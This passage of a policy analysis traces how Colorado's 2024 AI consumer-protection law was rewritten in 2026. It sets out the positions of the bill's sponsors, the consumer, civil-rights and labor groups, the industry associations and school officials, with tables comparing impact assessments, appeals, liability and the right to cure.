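By May the Chamber had taken an "amend" position on a bill that largely mirrored the draft, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026). Furman nevertheless praised the bill's balance at the hearing, and the other four known members who testified supported it. Members who voted yes could evidently still ask for amendments in public.

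The members voted unanimously to replace the 2024 law with a framework of this kind, but they had agreed to keep debating the text of the proposal.

### "Clear as mud"

Members told Coltrain and Klamann that they had not set up a process for getting the draft through the legislature, though Furman and others wanted to stay aligned as lawmakers and outside interests proposed amendments. Robinson wondered how the group could "stick together and oversee the draft in its current form", and said the process from there was "clear as mud". It was not certain who would sponsor the bill on the day of the announcement, but Senator Rodriguez told Axios the next day that he was willing to sponsor it.

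*Colorado lawmakers hit a familiar wall* (Daily Camera, 2025) reports that when the lawmakers' own deal fell apart in August 2025, some complained that the technology companies and the Chamber should have had more say in its terms before anyone announced it. In the working group, by contrast, several powerful interests had agreed on terms, but the legislators had not, and neither had any company, union or advocacy group without a seat.

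The argument for negotiating in private is that people can be candid. A consumer advocate can offer to give up impact assessments in exchange for a right to human review, and if the other side refuses, she hasn't conceded anything in public. A trade association can admit which duties its members could accept. Private bargaining also produces packages in which each concession depends on others. "Every substantive element of this framework represents a significant compromise," Abramson told the Senate committee in May.

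The results seem to support this argument, but any of several other differences between the two groups might explain them as well as privacy does. The 2024 task force debated in public and agreed on a few minor changes, while the later group met in private and produced a complete bill. The later group was also smaller, had a facilitator and no legislators, and worked under pressure from Washington with a fixed date approaching.

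One objection to such a deal is that it binds nobody outside the group that negotiated it, which was the main worry in March. Another is that outsiders cannot see what the members traded away or what they got in return. A legislator who wants to change one clause cannot tell which other clauses depend on it, and must take the members' word that the change would undo the whole agreement.

In May, members repeatedly pleaded with lawmakers to leave the bill as it was, according to Miami Herald's *After two years of struggle, lawmakers are poised to rewrite* (2026), because any change might break the truce. Rodriguez privately tried to bring back impact assessments and gave up. The deal held much better than Robinson had reason to expect, and the people left out of it had the most cause to complain. Ten witnesses at the 5 May hearing asked for amendments, and Furman is the only one known to have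 been in the working group. The other nine, who included representatives of Consumer Reports and a communications workers' union, had eight days before the session ended to change a text that the members had been negotiating since October.

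## How did the sponsors of the 2024 law respond?

Two of the three main sponsors of the 2024 law cautiously welcomed the March proposal, even though it would have repealed most of what they had passed. Senator Robert Rodriguez said within a day that he was willing to sponsor it as a bill. Representative Brianna Titone called it a good starting point but doubted that it would pass without significant changes. The third sponsor, Representative Manny Rutinel, has no known statement on it from that month.

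### What Rodriguez wanted beforehand

Rodriguez was still defending the 2024 law after the working group began meeting. "If I got really lucky, I wouldn't have to change anything," he said on Regulatory Oversight Podcast's *AI, Algorithms, and Accountability* (2026). The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke recorded the interview some weeks before it aired on 8 January. He said he struggled to understand why the industry fought so hard against a law that was "really asking them to try". He argued that new systems would make errors and that the law gave companies a defense if they found and fixed their own errors.

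Rodriguez conceded that some parts of the law needed work. Banks wanted to be sure that the law would not interfere with their fraud detection. The attorney general might need broader power to write rules. The law also had to be clearer about which decisions counted as consequential, because lawyers were telling clients that it covered almost anything. One member of the 2024 task force published photographs of medical equipment on a website, and a lawyer had advised that the law applied because it mentioned health care. Rodriguez thought this was plainly wrong, since the business was not discriminating against anyone. He also admitted that the sponsors, who had consulted the technology industry at length, had probably worked too little with small startups.

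The March proposal largely met all three requests. It excluded most fraud prevention, required the attorney general to write rules, and listed routine decisions it would not cover.

The March proposal also dropped risk assessments and the duty of care, both of which Rodriguez had already offered to give up. He said on the podcast that in the August 2025 special session he had been ready to settle for "pure disclosures and a right to correct". This makes his calm reaction in March easier to understand. But his August bill had combined those concessions with joint liability for developers and deployers, and the March proposal did not. His published comments from March do not mention liability.

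### From "the devil's in the details" to a willing sponsor

Rodriguez had not read the draft when Polis announced the agreement on 17 March. He declined through a spokeswoman to comment to The Denver Post. He told Colorado Public Radio that he appreciated the group's work and looked forward to reading the recommendations, but that "the devil's in the details". The Gazette reported that he would go through the draft over the coming days.

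He told the radio reporter his own requirements, which he could state without having read the text. He had told the governor's office that his priority was for consumers to know they had "access to the decision, and an opportunity to correct". He called these his core values and added that he wanted the law to have teeth. So although no legislator sat in the working group, Polis's staff knew what the proposal's most important reader in the Senate would look for, and they may well have told the group's members.

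By Wednesday he viewed the proposal more favorably. "They kept the framework and are attempting to keep the important parts," he told Axios, and he appreciated that the group was not "throwing the baby out with the bath water". He thought some areas needed tweaks, though Axios did not specify which. He still had to vet the draft but was willing to sponsor it.

The working group kept the 2024 law's framework only if that framework was mainly about disclosure. On the podcast, Rodriguez had described the law as "basically a disclosure and transparency bill" with some risk assessments and a duty to do no harm. By that description, the group kept the core and cut the additions. David Stauss, a privacy lawyer who appeared beside him, called it "an algorithm discrimination law", which would mean the group cut the core. Shook, Hardy & Bacon called the proposal a "near-total rewrite", which is closer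 to Stauss's view.

In the same interview, Rodriguez also said he had meant the law as a "chassis" of assessments and transparency, on which legislators could later build separate laws for employment, finance and other industries. The March proposal removed the assessments.

### His priorities compared with the text

**Notice.** The draft met this demand in a basic form, requiring only a posted sign or a link. But it dropped the 2024 law's general duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, such as a customer service chatbot that sounds human. Stauss recalled that Rodriguez had "felt passionately" about this duty while drafting the law. Rodriguez did not mention its removal in his published comments in March.

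Rodriguez's phrase "access to the decision" is ambiguous. The draft gave him what he wanted if he meant that people should learn what a company had decided and that software had played a part. But it no longer required companies to give their principal reasons, so it fell short if he meant that people should learn why they had been turned down. The second meaning seems closer to his view, since by May he was saying that people deserved "to know what criteria went into that decision", as Woodruff reported. Rodriguez could not have known in March whether the attorney general's rules would require companies to disclose those criteria.

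Of the things Rodriguez asked for, the draft most clearly delivered **an opportunity to correct** errors. If a lender rejected a man because its software had confused his debts with those of someone who shares his name, he could have the record fixed, but the lender would not have to reconsider its decision. For that he would need a human review, and Government Technology noted in March that the draft did not appear to guarantee one. On the podcast, Rodriguez had described the 2024 law as letting people "correct or appeal or change the decision", and the draft was much firmer on correcting errors than on appealing or changing decisions.

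The draft kept the attorney general's civil penalties but weakened them with the 90-day right to cure, which had no end date. That was the obvious clause to attack if he wanted a law with teeth. In May, the only change he said he had requested was an expiry date for it.

Axios also reported that Rodriguez was reassured because the group had kept important provisions about transparency and discrimination. The part about discrimination is hard to reconcile with the draft, which no longer required companies to look for discrimination. The remaining discrimination provisions mainly covered how courts should divide the blame in lawsuits.

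Rodriguez may have had those clauses in mind, or he may not have finished reading the draft. The words are Axios' paraphrase, from a story that wrongly said the draft prohibited discrimination itself, so they are weak evidence that he had concluded the draft protected people from biased software. By May he was openly saying that he had wanted developers to test their algorithms for discrimination.

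### Titone's doubts and Rutinel's silence

The official record of a 2024 House committee hearing (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) lists Titone and Rutinel as the bill's co-prime sponsors, the members who formally lead a bill through the chamber.

Titone's comments in March were mostly about procedure. She told Colorado Public Radio that the recommendations were a good place to start, but that it was unclear whether a similar bill could pass without significant changes. She said they were a meaningful step forward "only if the proposed bill can stay on this trajectory". She added in an emailed statement to StateScoop (*Colorado releases new AI Policy framework aimed revising the state’s 2024 law*) that there was "no telling" how legislators would introduce a bill and change it. She found the amount of compromise encouraging, despite the caveats attached to many of the yes votes.

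She also told StateScoop that legislators were absent from the group "by design because of open meeting laws." Polis had said he was turning to the people who knew the issue best, and both reasons can be true. If Titone is right, whoever designed the group expected that including legislators would make the talks subject to open meeting laws, and left them out partly so that the members could negotiate in private.

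Titone had taken her name off the August 2025 bill in protest when Rodriguez reduced it to a delay, so even a cautious welcome from her was useful to the proposal's supporters. In her published remarks, she did not say whether she could accept losing the impact assessments or the duty of care. She had expected significant changes to the proposal, but Rodriguez said the bill he introduced in May was "98%" the group's proposal, according to Colorado Politics.

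Press coverage of the March release does not quote Rutinel, and the only evidence of his position comes later. The Colorado General Assembly's record of the bill as introduced lists Representatives Duran and Bacon as its lead House sponsors, followed by Titone, but does not list Rutinel. He does appear among the many sponsors of the signed act, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), so he was evidently willing to support the final text. His sponsorship does not show what he thought of the March draft, or whether he regretted its removal of parts of his own law.

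### Why Rodriguez's consent mattered

After the proposal's release, Shook, Hardy & Bacon wrote that finding a legislator to file it was "likely a formality" and that it had a strong chance even against competing bills. The firm pointed to the range of groups that Polis said supported it. This assessment underrates the influence of Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader. Coltrain and Klamann wrote that he had kept a "tight grip" on earlier proposals and had made clear he intended to be involved in this one.

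During the August 2025 special session, Rodriguez's bill was stuck in the Senate Appropriations Committee, where Democrats had a four-to-three majority and one of them, Jeff Bridges, appeared to oppose it. According to The Colorado Sun, Rodriguez took the "extraordinary step" of changing the committee's makeup to five Democrats and two Republicans, and another senator replaced Bridges. Changing a committee mid-session is highly unusual, especially for one bill. The committee then passed the bill by four votes to three.

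Rodriguez had also withdrawn a bill of his own in May 2025. Coltrain and Klamann write that he did so when it became clear that others would make changes he did not like, while The Sum & Substance reports that he did so because few participants backed it. Both accounts could be accurate, because a sponsor without enough votes cannot stop other people's amendments. Either way, the withdrawal gave the working group reason to think that a deal Rodriguez disliked might never reach a vote, in which case the 2024 law would take effect on 30 June as written.

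He could stop a bill or carry one that the industry accepted, but he could not force one on the industry. Even after he had remade the committee, the August bill collapsed over liability. According to The Sum & Substance, the Senate passed it 32 to 2 only after he cut it down to a delay. The March proposal already had the backing of the Chamber of Commerce and the technology association, at least in outline, so he only had to carry it. His sponsorship probably also reassured Democrats who had voted for the 2024 law and might have hesitated to dismantle it. Bridges, whom he had needed out of the way in August, is among the sponsors of the 2026 act.

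Blocking the deal by refusing to sponsor it in his last regular session would have been risky for Rodriguez too, because he could have ended up with no law at all. Shook, Hardy & Bacon warned that lawsuits and funding threats from Washington might persuade legislators to repeal the 2024 law.

### Six weeks without a bill

None of the three sponsors is known to have commented publicly on the proposal between 19 March and the end of April. On 9 April Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado in federal court to stop the 2024 law before it took effect. Woodruff (2026), in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law*, reported the next day that nobody had yet introduced a bill based on the working group's draft, and quoted none of the sponsors on the draft.

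The lawsuit weakened Rodriguez's position during those weeks, because his strongest leverage was that the 2024 law would take effect if the talks failed. In late April, with both sides' agreement, a federal judge blocked the state from enforcing the law for 14 days, Colorado Politics reported. Under the same agreement, xAI would not have to ask for a longer injunction until the state had finished writing rules for the 2024 law or its replacement. Companies therefore had less reason to fear the law's 30 June start date than in March. Rodriguez introduced the replacement on 1 May, twelve days before the session ended, and described it in The Sum & Substance's *Rodriguez introduces new AI bill, drawing kudos from business and consumer groups* (2026) as "more just like a notice bill".

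## How did consumer, civil rights and labor groups respond?

The advocacy groups in the working group voted for the March proposal but said little publicly about its contents. Marissa Molina of the Community Economic Defense Project praised it on the day of its release. Anaya Robinson of the ACLU of Colorado spoke only about the process. A coalition that both organizations joined a week later did not mention the proposal in its launch statement. Several national groups that had defended the 2024 law seem to have published nothing about the draft that month. Many of these groups had earlier asked for a much stronger law.

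### What the groups wanted in 2024

Labor and consumer groups never thought the 2024 law was strong enough. They opposed the original bill, according to *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205)*, a set of slides that a coalition of them prepared for the first task force. Many of the clauses that companies wanted to change were already compromises. For example, the original bill let companies withhold anything they considered "confidential or proprietary". The groups objected, and the final law protected only trade secrets and required companies to tell consumers when they withheld something for that reason. The coalition warned that it would push for changes in the other direction if legislators reopened such clauses.

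The coalition had 13 members. Six were from Colorado, including the ACLU of Colorado, the state AFL-CIO (a federation of unions) and Towards Justice, a nonprofit law firm. The national members included Consumer Reports, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). In a letter that Consumer Federation of America (2024) published in December 2024, they asked policymakers to keep five parts of the law:

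- its broad definition of covered systems
- notice to consumers about the use and purpose of a system
- impact assessments that test for discrimination
- the right to learn the principal reasons for a decision and to appeal to a human
- the attorney general's authority to write rules

The March proposal fully preserved only the last of these. It dropped the impact assessments and at least partly cut back the other three.

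The coalition's letter also asked for a ban on selling or using discriminatory systems, tests of whether systems measured what they were supposed to, and a right for consumers and local district attorneys to sue. The coalition wanted explanations to be "actionable". As an example, the slides cite Minnesota's privacy law, which lets a rejected applicant ask what she might have done to get a different decision. The coalition would have allowed a right to cure only if a company could show that the violation was inadvertent, affected fewer than 100 consumers, and would not have been found through reasonable diligence. The March proposal gave nearly every company 90 days to cure a violation.

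The coalition argued that a narrower threshold for coverage would "eviscerate" the law. People often don't know that a company is using software to judge them, and the company may prefer to keep it that way. If the law covers only software with enough influence on the decision, the company decides in private whether its own software qualifies. If it decides the software doesn't, it sends no notice, and nobody outside the company knows there is anything to challenge.

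The coalition gave the example of New York City's ordinance on hiring software, which applies only to systems that effectively replace or dominate human judgment. Citing a study by academic and public interest researchers, the coalition said companies had almost totally ignored the ordinance. An employer could claim that its managers made the final decision, even if they approved whatever the software recommended.

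The March threshold was easier to meet than New York's, since the software did not have to dominate the decision. But a landlord would still have decided privately whether a score had changed the result, and a tenant who received no notice would have had little reason to ask. By the coalition's reasoning, this concession could have undermined the notices that were the proposal's main benefit.

Advocates defended the law, but the coalition wanted to replace its duty of reasonable care with a ban on discrimination. It pointed out that anti-discrimination law generally prohibits discrimination whether or not a company took care to avoid it. The coalition feared that a duty of care would signal a laxer standard for discrimination by software than for discrimination by people, even though one biased system could violate the rights of thousands. The March proposal included neither the duty nor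 a ban.

### The AI Sunshine Act

By August 2025 many of the groups were ready to accept much less. Advocates had helped create the AI Sunshine Act, the bill that Senator Rodriguez took into that month's special session. Forseth writes in *Fighting against AI Discrimination and Overreach at the State Capitol* that the Colorado AFL-CIO proposed it in a coalition with 50 other state and national organizations. The bill's supporters included CDT, the ACLU of Colorado, the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition and the National Employment Law Project, according to Government Technology. According to EPIC (2025), which testified for the bill, public interest and labor groups had negotiated it with schools, hospitals, banks and small businesses.

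EPIC wrote that the bill would reduce the 2024 law to "only the most important individual rights". People would know when a company used an algorithm in a consequential decision, get an explanation of how and why it reached the decision, and be able to see and correct their data. EPIC did not list impact assessments among the provisions that would remain.

According to the ACLU of Colorado's announcement, developers would have had to warn deployers that a system could lead to violations of civil rights or consumer protection law. If a system did lead to a violation, the developer would have shared responsibility with the deployer unless it could show that the deployer had misused the system. The purpose was to give developers a reason to work with their customers against bias. A software company that might have to pay for a landlord's discrimination would probably test its product even if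 no law required it to.

Simon and The Sum & Substance disagree about when joint liability entered the bill. The announcement came out before the session began, so Simon seems to be right that joint liability was there from an early stage. The exception for misuse may have been the safe harbor that Rodriguez removed during the session, which would explain why the issue seemed new to companies that Sunday night.

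The groups had a practical reason to accept less than they wanted. A rival measure, House Bill 25B-1008, would have repealed the 2024 law and replaced it with almost nothing. EPIC said the bill merely restated that discrimination laws apply to businesses that use AI and that businesses may not lie to customers about using it.

Some advocates still wanted to strengthen the law. On 11 August TechEquity Action, which had signed the 2024 letter, asked Polis to expand the law to more systems. Its letter, *A Call to Strengthen Colorado's AI Leadership in the Special Session* (2025), warned that if Colorado weakened the law, other states would conclude that "corporate pressure works".

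The Sunshine Act's attempt to rewrite the AI Act failed, and only the delay passed. Forseth blamed Google, Amazon, the state and national chambers of commerce, and the software company Workday, and predicted "more fighting" in 2026.

The bill is a useful midpoint for measuring what the groups conceded:

| | Coalition's demands, 2024 | AI Sunshine Act, August 2025 | March proposal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
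| Tests for discrimination | Keep and extend impact assessments | Dropped | Dropped |
| Explanation | Principal reasons, and what the person could change | How and why the company reached the decision | The decision and the system's role in it |
| Human appeal | Keep | Not in the ACLU's or EPIC's summary | If commercially reasonable |
| Developers and discrimination | A ban on selling discriminatory systems | Joint responsibility unless the deployer misused the system | A share according to fault, for intended uses only |

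The groups that backed the Sunshine Act had given up mandatory testing seven months before the March proposal. Between August and March, they lost mainly the fuller explanation and joint liability.

The change in liability matters most when one defendant cannot pay. Suppose a court finds a bankrupt landlord 60 percent responsible for discriminating against a renter and a software company 40 percent responsible. Under joint and several liability, the renter could collect all of her damages from the software company. Under the March proposal, she would generally collect 40 percent.

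### What working group members said in March

Few advocates appear in the press coverage of the release. The Gazette, The Sum & Substance and KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026) quoted no consumer, civil rights or labor groups. The two advocates' statements from that day come from Coltrain and Klamann's story.

**Marissa Molina** called the framework "real progress toward fairer technology accountability". The 2024 law demanded more of companies but was not in force in March, so she was probably comparing the proposal with having no such law in force. She said her organization would work in the legislature to keep the framework centered on consumers, make it work in practice, and ensure it provided "a foundation for adapting to future technology and emerging harms". She did not mention impact assessments, liability or the right to cure.

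Her organization had probably put more into the deal than any other advocacy group. Her colleague Sam Gilman, who acted as go-between for the business and consumer sides, presumably spent much of his time on liability and enforcement, the issues that divided them most. He seems to have made no public comment on the proposal in March, so it is unclear which concessions he thought worthwhile or had advised the consumer groups to accept.

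Anaya Robinson, the public policy director of the ACLU of Colorado, wondered on 17 March how the group would hold together, but did not say whether the draft was good. A week later, in the new coalition's launch statement, Robinson said that AI is only as good as its data, and that because data often contains gaps and biases, humans must play an active role in "shaping, correcting, and guiding" the systems. This is an equally good argument for the human review in the March proposal and for the discrimination tests that the proposal left out, but Robinson did not discuss either.

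**Adam Fox** is the deputy director of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, which represents patients and people with health insurance. Westword's *"Massive Amounts of Money" Doomed Colorado's Landmark 2024 AI Law, Says Sponsor* identifies him as a member of the working group, making him the seventh member named in the press. He has no known statement on the March proposal. In the coalition's launch statement, he complained that patients rarely know when AI systems affect their care, and he defended the deal at the bill's first hearing in May.

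### The People's Alliance for Responsible Technology

On 24 March, a week after the release, 16 organizations launched the People's Alliance for Responsible Technology. Only some of them had taken part in the talks:

| Role in the working group | Alliance members |
|---|---|
| Press reports name a representative as a member | ACLU of Colorado, Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, Community Economic Defense Project |
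| Probably had a seat, judging by the order of witnesses in May | Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition, Colorado Education Association |
| No known seat | AARP Colorado, American Association of University Professors–Boulder, A. Philip Randolph Institute in Denver, CDT, Colorado AFL-CIO, Colorado Common Cause, Communications Workers 7799, the Sheet Metal, Air, Rail and Transportation Workers, Teamsters Local 455, Towards Justice, Women's Foundation of Colorado |

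Some organizations in the last row may have held seats that the press did not report. Five alliance members had signed the 2024 letter: the ACLU of Colorado, CDT, the Colorado AFL-CIO, Teamsters Local 455 and Towards Justice.

Towards Justice published the launch statement, which accuses large technology companies of buying politicians, spying on workers, and "advancing legislation to exempt themselves from responsibility". The statement is not clearly an attack on the March proposal, because it mentions neither the proposal nor the working group, and at least three of the alliance's members had just voted for the proposal through their representatives.

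The alliance demanded that companies tell people when AI affects a consequential decision, that people be able to challenge the outcome, and that they have "recourse when companies cause harm". It promised to work to bring legislation into line with these values.

The March proposal largely met the demand for information, as long as the company accepted that its software met the threshold for coverage. It partly met the demand for a right to challenge an outcome, because people could correct their data and ask for a human review, which the company might refuse. The demand for "recourse" was vague. A supporter of the proposal could say that enforcement by the attorney general was enough, while the signers of the 2024 letter had wanted individuals to be able to sue. The statement does not ask for a private right of action, impact assessments or a ban on discriminatory systems. Its demands were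 broad enough for organizations that had negotiated the compromise to join others that had not.

The individual quotations are just as general. Dennis Dougherty, executive director of the Colorado AFL-CIO, compared the fight over AI to earlier ones in which companies argued that rideshare firms were not taxi companies and that lending apps were not lenders. He complained that technology companies hire lobbyists to win exemptions from rules that everyone else must follow. Nina DiSalvo, policy director of Towards Justice, wanted the alliance to counter the technology companies' influence, but also said that Colorado entrepreneurs should be able to thrive using the latest technology.

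The statement also cites a Consumer Reports poll as evidence of public unease. In the poll, 72 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with AI in job screening and interviews, 66 percent with its use for loans and for housing, and 58 percent with its use in medical diagnosis or treatment. These figures support the case for some regulation, but they do not show whether people would have preferred the 2024 law or the March proposal.

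### The national groups

Consumer Reports, EPIC and CDT do not appear to have published their own statements on the proposal in March. Travis Hall, CDT's director for state engagement, did comment in the alliance's launch statement, though. He said a lack of transparency about AI decisions is a problem for the people subject to those decisions, for regulators, and for companies that use the tools without understanding the risks. He did not say whether the proposal offered enough transparency.

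Neither Consumer Reports nor EPIC belonged to the alliance at its launch, though both had worked on Colorado's law for well over a year. Consumer Reports' *CR joins allies in explaining what to know about Colorado's AI law* describes a two-page briefing for legislators that the organization wrote with four groups that later joined the alliance. It cites a May 2024 survey of more than 2,000 adults in which overwhelming majorities wanted explanations of AI hiring decisions and a right to correct the data.

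EPIC's earliest known comment on the rewrite dates from 14 May, after the legislature had passed the bill. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) criticizes the new law for removing important safety and testing requirements, exempting many of the industries likely to use the technology, and not letting individuals sue. The March proposal had already dropped the same requirements and ruled out new private lawsuits, so EPIC could have made these criticisms two months earlier. Perhaps it was waiting for an actual bill or leaving the matter to its partners in Colorado. The national groups' silence in March does not show that they supported the proposal. Consumer Reports, for example, asked for amendments at the first hearing.

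### Why accept a weaker law?

None of the groups publicly explained in March why it had accepted less than it once demanded. They gave most of their reasons in early May, while urging legislators to pass the resulting bill.

Robinson told senators on 5 May that the bill was "an important step" toward letting people understand how these systems shape decisions about their lives, Axios reported. Fox said "tradeoffs and concessions were made on all sides" and warned that changes from outside the working group could upset the balance. Dougherty, whose federation had no known seat on the working group, told Colorado Politics on 1 May that the compromise offered a way to hold companies accountable.

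The groups' earlier statements help explain their reasoning. In 2024 the coalition had called it a fundamental problem that people don't know which companies use these systems. The ACLU of Colorado said in August 2025 that people had to understand the systems' role so that existing laws could "be brought to bear" on them. On this view, disclosure is a way to enforce existing laws against discrimination and unfair business practices.

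The March proposal would have helped in one important way, by letting a person who was turned down ask for the name, version and developer of the software. If thirty rejected tenants took this information to a firm like Towards Justice, its lawyers could discover that the same program had scored all of them. The lawyers would still have to prove that the program discriminated, without the test results that the 2024 law would have required companies to produce.

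Advocates may also have seen the deal as a first step. David Seligman, the executive director of Towards Justice, had said in August that the Sunshine Act was "not the final word", and Molina spoke of a foundation in March. Mandatory notices would at least show how widely companies used the technology, which could help the groups argue for stronger rules later.

Fear of ending up with nothing probably also influenced these advocates, though none gave it as a reason in March. They had seen what a full repeal might look like in the House bill of August 2025. Rodriguez, their closest ally in the legislature, told senators in May that the new bill responded to the Trump administration's decision to take a different direction on AI, according to Westword.

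The compromise could also weaken protections outside Colorado. In 2024, the coalition had argued that the law needed strengthening partly because other states were looking to it as a model. If those states copied the rewrite instead, their laws would not require impact assessments, and national groups such as Consumer Reports and EPIC would have to fight for that requirement again elsewhere. The Colorado groups had more reason to care about getting some protection in their own state that year.

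The groups that had negotiated the deal also had more reason to defend it. Robinson and Fox spoke in favor of the bill at the May hearing. But a communications workers' union, probably the local that joined the alliance in March, asked for changes.

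## How did technology companies, business associations and public institutions respond?

The business and school representatives in the working group welcomed the March proposal, mainly because it removed duties they considered expensive or impossible to meet. The proposal gave the technology industry most of what its associations had requested in December 2024 and, on some points, more. The industry lost most clearly on appeals, which it had wanted to replace with complaints to the attorney general.

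### The industry's list of December 2024

The Colorado Technology Association, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a national association of technology companies, proposed clause-by-clause amendments to the 2024 law in *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024), a draft dated 20 December. Mark Champoux presented the amendments to the legislature's task force on the groups' behalf. His slides, *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* (2024), condense them into five key proposals: clearer definitions, a right to cure, and changes to appeals, self-reporting and disclosures to the attorney general. The March proposal fully or largely met all of these except the one on appeals.

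| | Associations' request, December 2024 | March proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic discrimination | Define it as a violation of existing anti-discrimination law | Term deleted; existing law applies |
| Consequential decisions | Define the fields more narrowly | Some fields narrower, with a long list of exclusions |
| Systems covered | Exempt more technologies, including internal business tools | Higher threshold and many exclusions, but none for internal tools in general |
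| Right to cure | 90 days, with legal action only if the company fails to fix the violation | 90 days, except for knowing or repeated violations; court orders still possible |
| Appeals | Replace with complaints to the attorney general | Human review if commercially reasonable |
| Self-reporting of discrimination | Remove the duty | Duty removed |
| Disclosures to the attorney general | Only if he has reasonable cause to suspect a violation | No special duty to disclose |

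The associations objected to the 2024 law's phrase "unlawful differential treatment or impact" because they thought it was potentially vague. The working group deleted the whole concept of algorithmic discrimination, which resolved the objection. MultiState's *Colorado Moves to Scale Back Landmark AI Law Amid Industry Pushback* lists that concept among the parts of the law that industry groups had criticized.

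They got less of what they wanted on scope. They had wanted housing decisions to count only if they concerned a primary residence, but the March proposal covered the lease or purchase of any home in Colorado, including second homes such as ski condos. They had also asked to exempt AI intended for a "preparatory task" before a consequential decision. With that exemption, an employer whose software picked the best 20 of 500 résumés could have argued that the software only did preparatory work for a manager's decision. The March proposal made this argument hard to make, since it listed ranking among the ways that software can affect an outcome.

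The associations argued that the right to cure would encourage compliance without punishing "good faith actors" who missed a technical requirement of a new law. The working group's exception for knowing violations is consistent with that argument, because a company that knowingly breaks the law is not acting in good faith.

They argued that requiring a company to report itself for discrimination "may be legally problematic." They also objected to the attorney general's power under the 2024 law to demand a company's risk policies and impact assessments without first suspecting a violation. The working group went further than they had asked and proposed dropping the requirement for these documents.

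**Appeals** were the exception. The March proposal let a person turned down with the help of AI correct her data and ask for a human review. The associations proposed that she instead be able to report her concerns to the attorney general, who could use such reports to spot trends and decide whom to investigate. Their rewritten clause apparently dropped her right to correct her data as well. If a tenant screening program wrongly attributed an eviction to a renter, she could complain to the attorney general but would have no way under this law to get her own application reconsidered.

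The associations' idea had some merit, because a central office that collects complaints can spot patterns that a single renter can't. The March proposal included no such complaint procedure, but the working group could have offered both.

### More than the industry had asked for

The associations' December list kept the most demanding parts of the 2024 law: the duty of reasonable care, risk management programs and impact assessments. The March proposal dropped all three. The associations would have limited developers' duty of care to known risks from intended and contracted uses. They would also have given a presumption of compliance to companies that followed a recognized risk management framework, and required no more than one impact assessment a year for each system.

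The associations may not have been content with those duties. They were proposing amendments to a law passed only seven months earlier and probably asked for what they thought they could get. Their position improved later, when Senator Rodriguez himself offered to give up the duty of care and the risk assessments.

Some of the associations' other requests failed. They wanted companies to be able to withhold any "confidential or proprietary information", wording that consumer groups had already opposed in 2024. The March proposal protected only trade secrets and information that other laws shield from disclosure. The associations also wanted to bar the attorney general from adding requirements through rules, arguing that such open-ended power would violate Colorado's constitution. The working group included no such express limit and told him to write rules on the notices people would receive.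 The December list would have fully exempted lenders subject to the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but the March proposal only allowed them to combine two notices.

In December 2024, Champoux listed two of the most disputed questions as subject to further review: the definition of "substantial factor" and the exceptions for small businesses. The working group settled both in March 2026 by raising the threshold for coverage and dropping the small-business exemption.

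State leaders had already promised some of what the associations requested, so the industry's success rate does not show that it dictated the draft. Champoux began his slides with the June 2024 letter from Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez, who had promised to narrow the law and to replace advance disclosure with enforcement after the fact. The plan for appeals also built on the letter, in which the three had proposed tying the right of appeal to the attorney general's power to investigate.

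### What business members said in March

The Colorado Technology Association was the most guarded of the business members. Its president, Brittany Morris Saunders, said it looked forward to "continuing the dialogue on how to protect consumers while enabling innovation to thrive", The Colorado Sun reported. Her statement did not specify the "targeted revisions" the association wanted. These could plausibly include the requests from December 2024 that the working group had not granted, such as wider protection for confidential information or tighter limits on the attorney general's rules. But the association's priorities may have changed in the fifteen months since.

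**Adam Burrows**, a co-founder of Range Ventures, voted for the draft as written and was much more enthusiastic. His firm works with dozens of companies, many in Colorado. He told Coltrain and Klamann that the 2024 law would have affected all of them and that it imposed "massive, unnecessary and pointless burdens on businesses". He called the new protections "much more surgical" and thought the draft struck a good balance, particularly for small and medium-sized businesses.

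An investor in young companies had good reason to dislike the 2024 law, because its small-business exemption covered only deployers. A startup with ten employees that sold a résumé-ranking program would have had to meet all of a developer's duties. Burrows did not say how many of his firm's companies sold such products. The burden would have been lighter than he suggested for those that had fewer than 50 employees and only used other companies' software.

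Burrows told The Gazette that ending the compliance and reporting requirements was a huge win for consumers as well as businesses. Consumers could gain if startups offered better or cheaper services as a result, but the lost tests and reports had some value for people whom biased software might turn down.

Lawyers for employers likewise thought the proposal would greatly reduce their clients' work. MeriTalk's *Revised Colorado AI Framework Wins Governor's Support* quotes the law firm Fisher & Phillips as saying the framework would remove the original law's "most burdensome requirements (including mandatory bias audits)". The 2024 law let companies do these assessments and annual reviews themselves, without an outside inspector.

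Loren Furman, the president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, was especially pleased with the division of liability and the bar on new private lawsuits, according to The Sum & Substance. When the August 2025 deal collapsed over joint liability, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce (2025) had said that joint liability would have raised legal risks for all businesses. Dividing liability by fault suited both software companies and their customers, because neither would have to pay for the other's misconduct.

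The bar on private lawsuits was a smaller change, because the 2024 law had not allowed them either. It benefited the Chamber because consumer groups, which had asked for a right to sue in 2024, had now agreed to a replacement law without one.

Furman wanted legislators to change the agreement as little as possible. "We found alignment with divergent groups in a lot of areas," she told The Sum & Substance, adding that she hoped "the bulk of the fundamentals" would survive because the agreement had taken so much work. In remarks the Chamber reposted from The Denver Post's *Task force reaches framework on new AI legislation*, she said she hoped the text would stay "as intact as it can be" but noted that "people have opinions in the legislature".

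Her position was slightly awkward because working group members were still sending in revisions themselves. The Chamber evidently distinguished between adjustments the members requested and changes that legislators or outside groups might impose, but legislators did not have to accept that distinction.

### Schools and hospitals

Some public institutions also feared the 2024 law. **Roger Gose**, director of technology for the Garfield County school district, represented the Colorado Association of School Executives and its affiliate for technology leaders. He told The Gazette that small and medium-sized districts lacked the money and staff to comply with the law.

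A school district that uses software to decide which students may enter an advanced mathematics program is making a decision about an educational opportunity. Under the 2024 law, it would have had all the duties of a deployer unless it had fewer than 50 employees and qualified for the partial exemption. Gose's argument is therefore strongest for districts just above that limit, which would have had all the duties and perhaps one or two people to carry them out. He did not estimate the cost.

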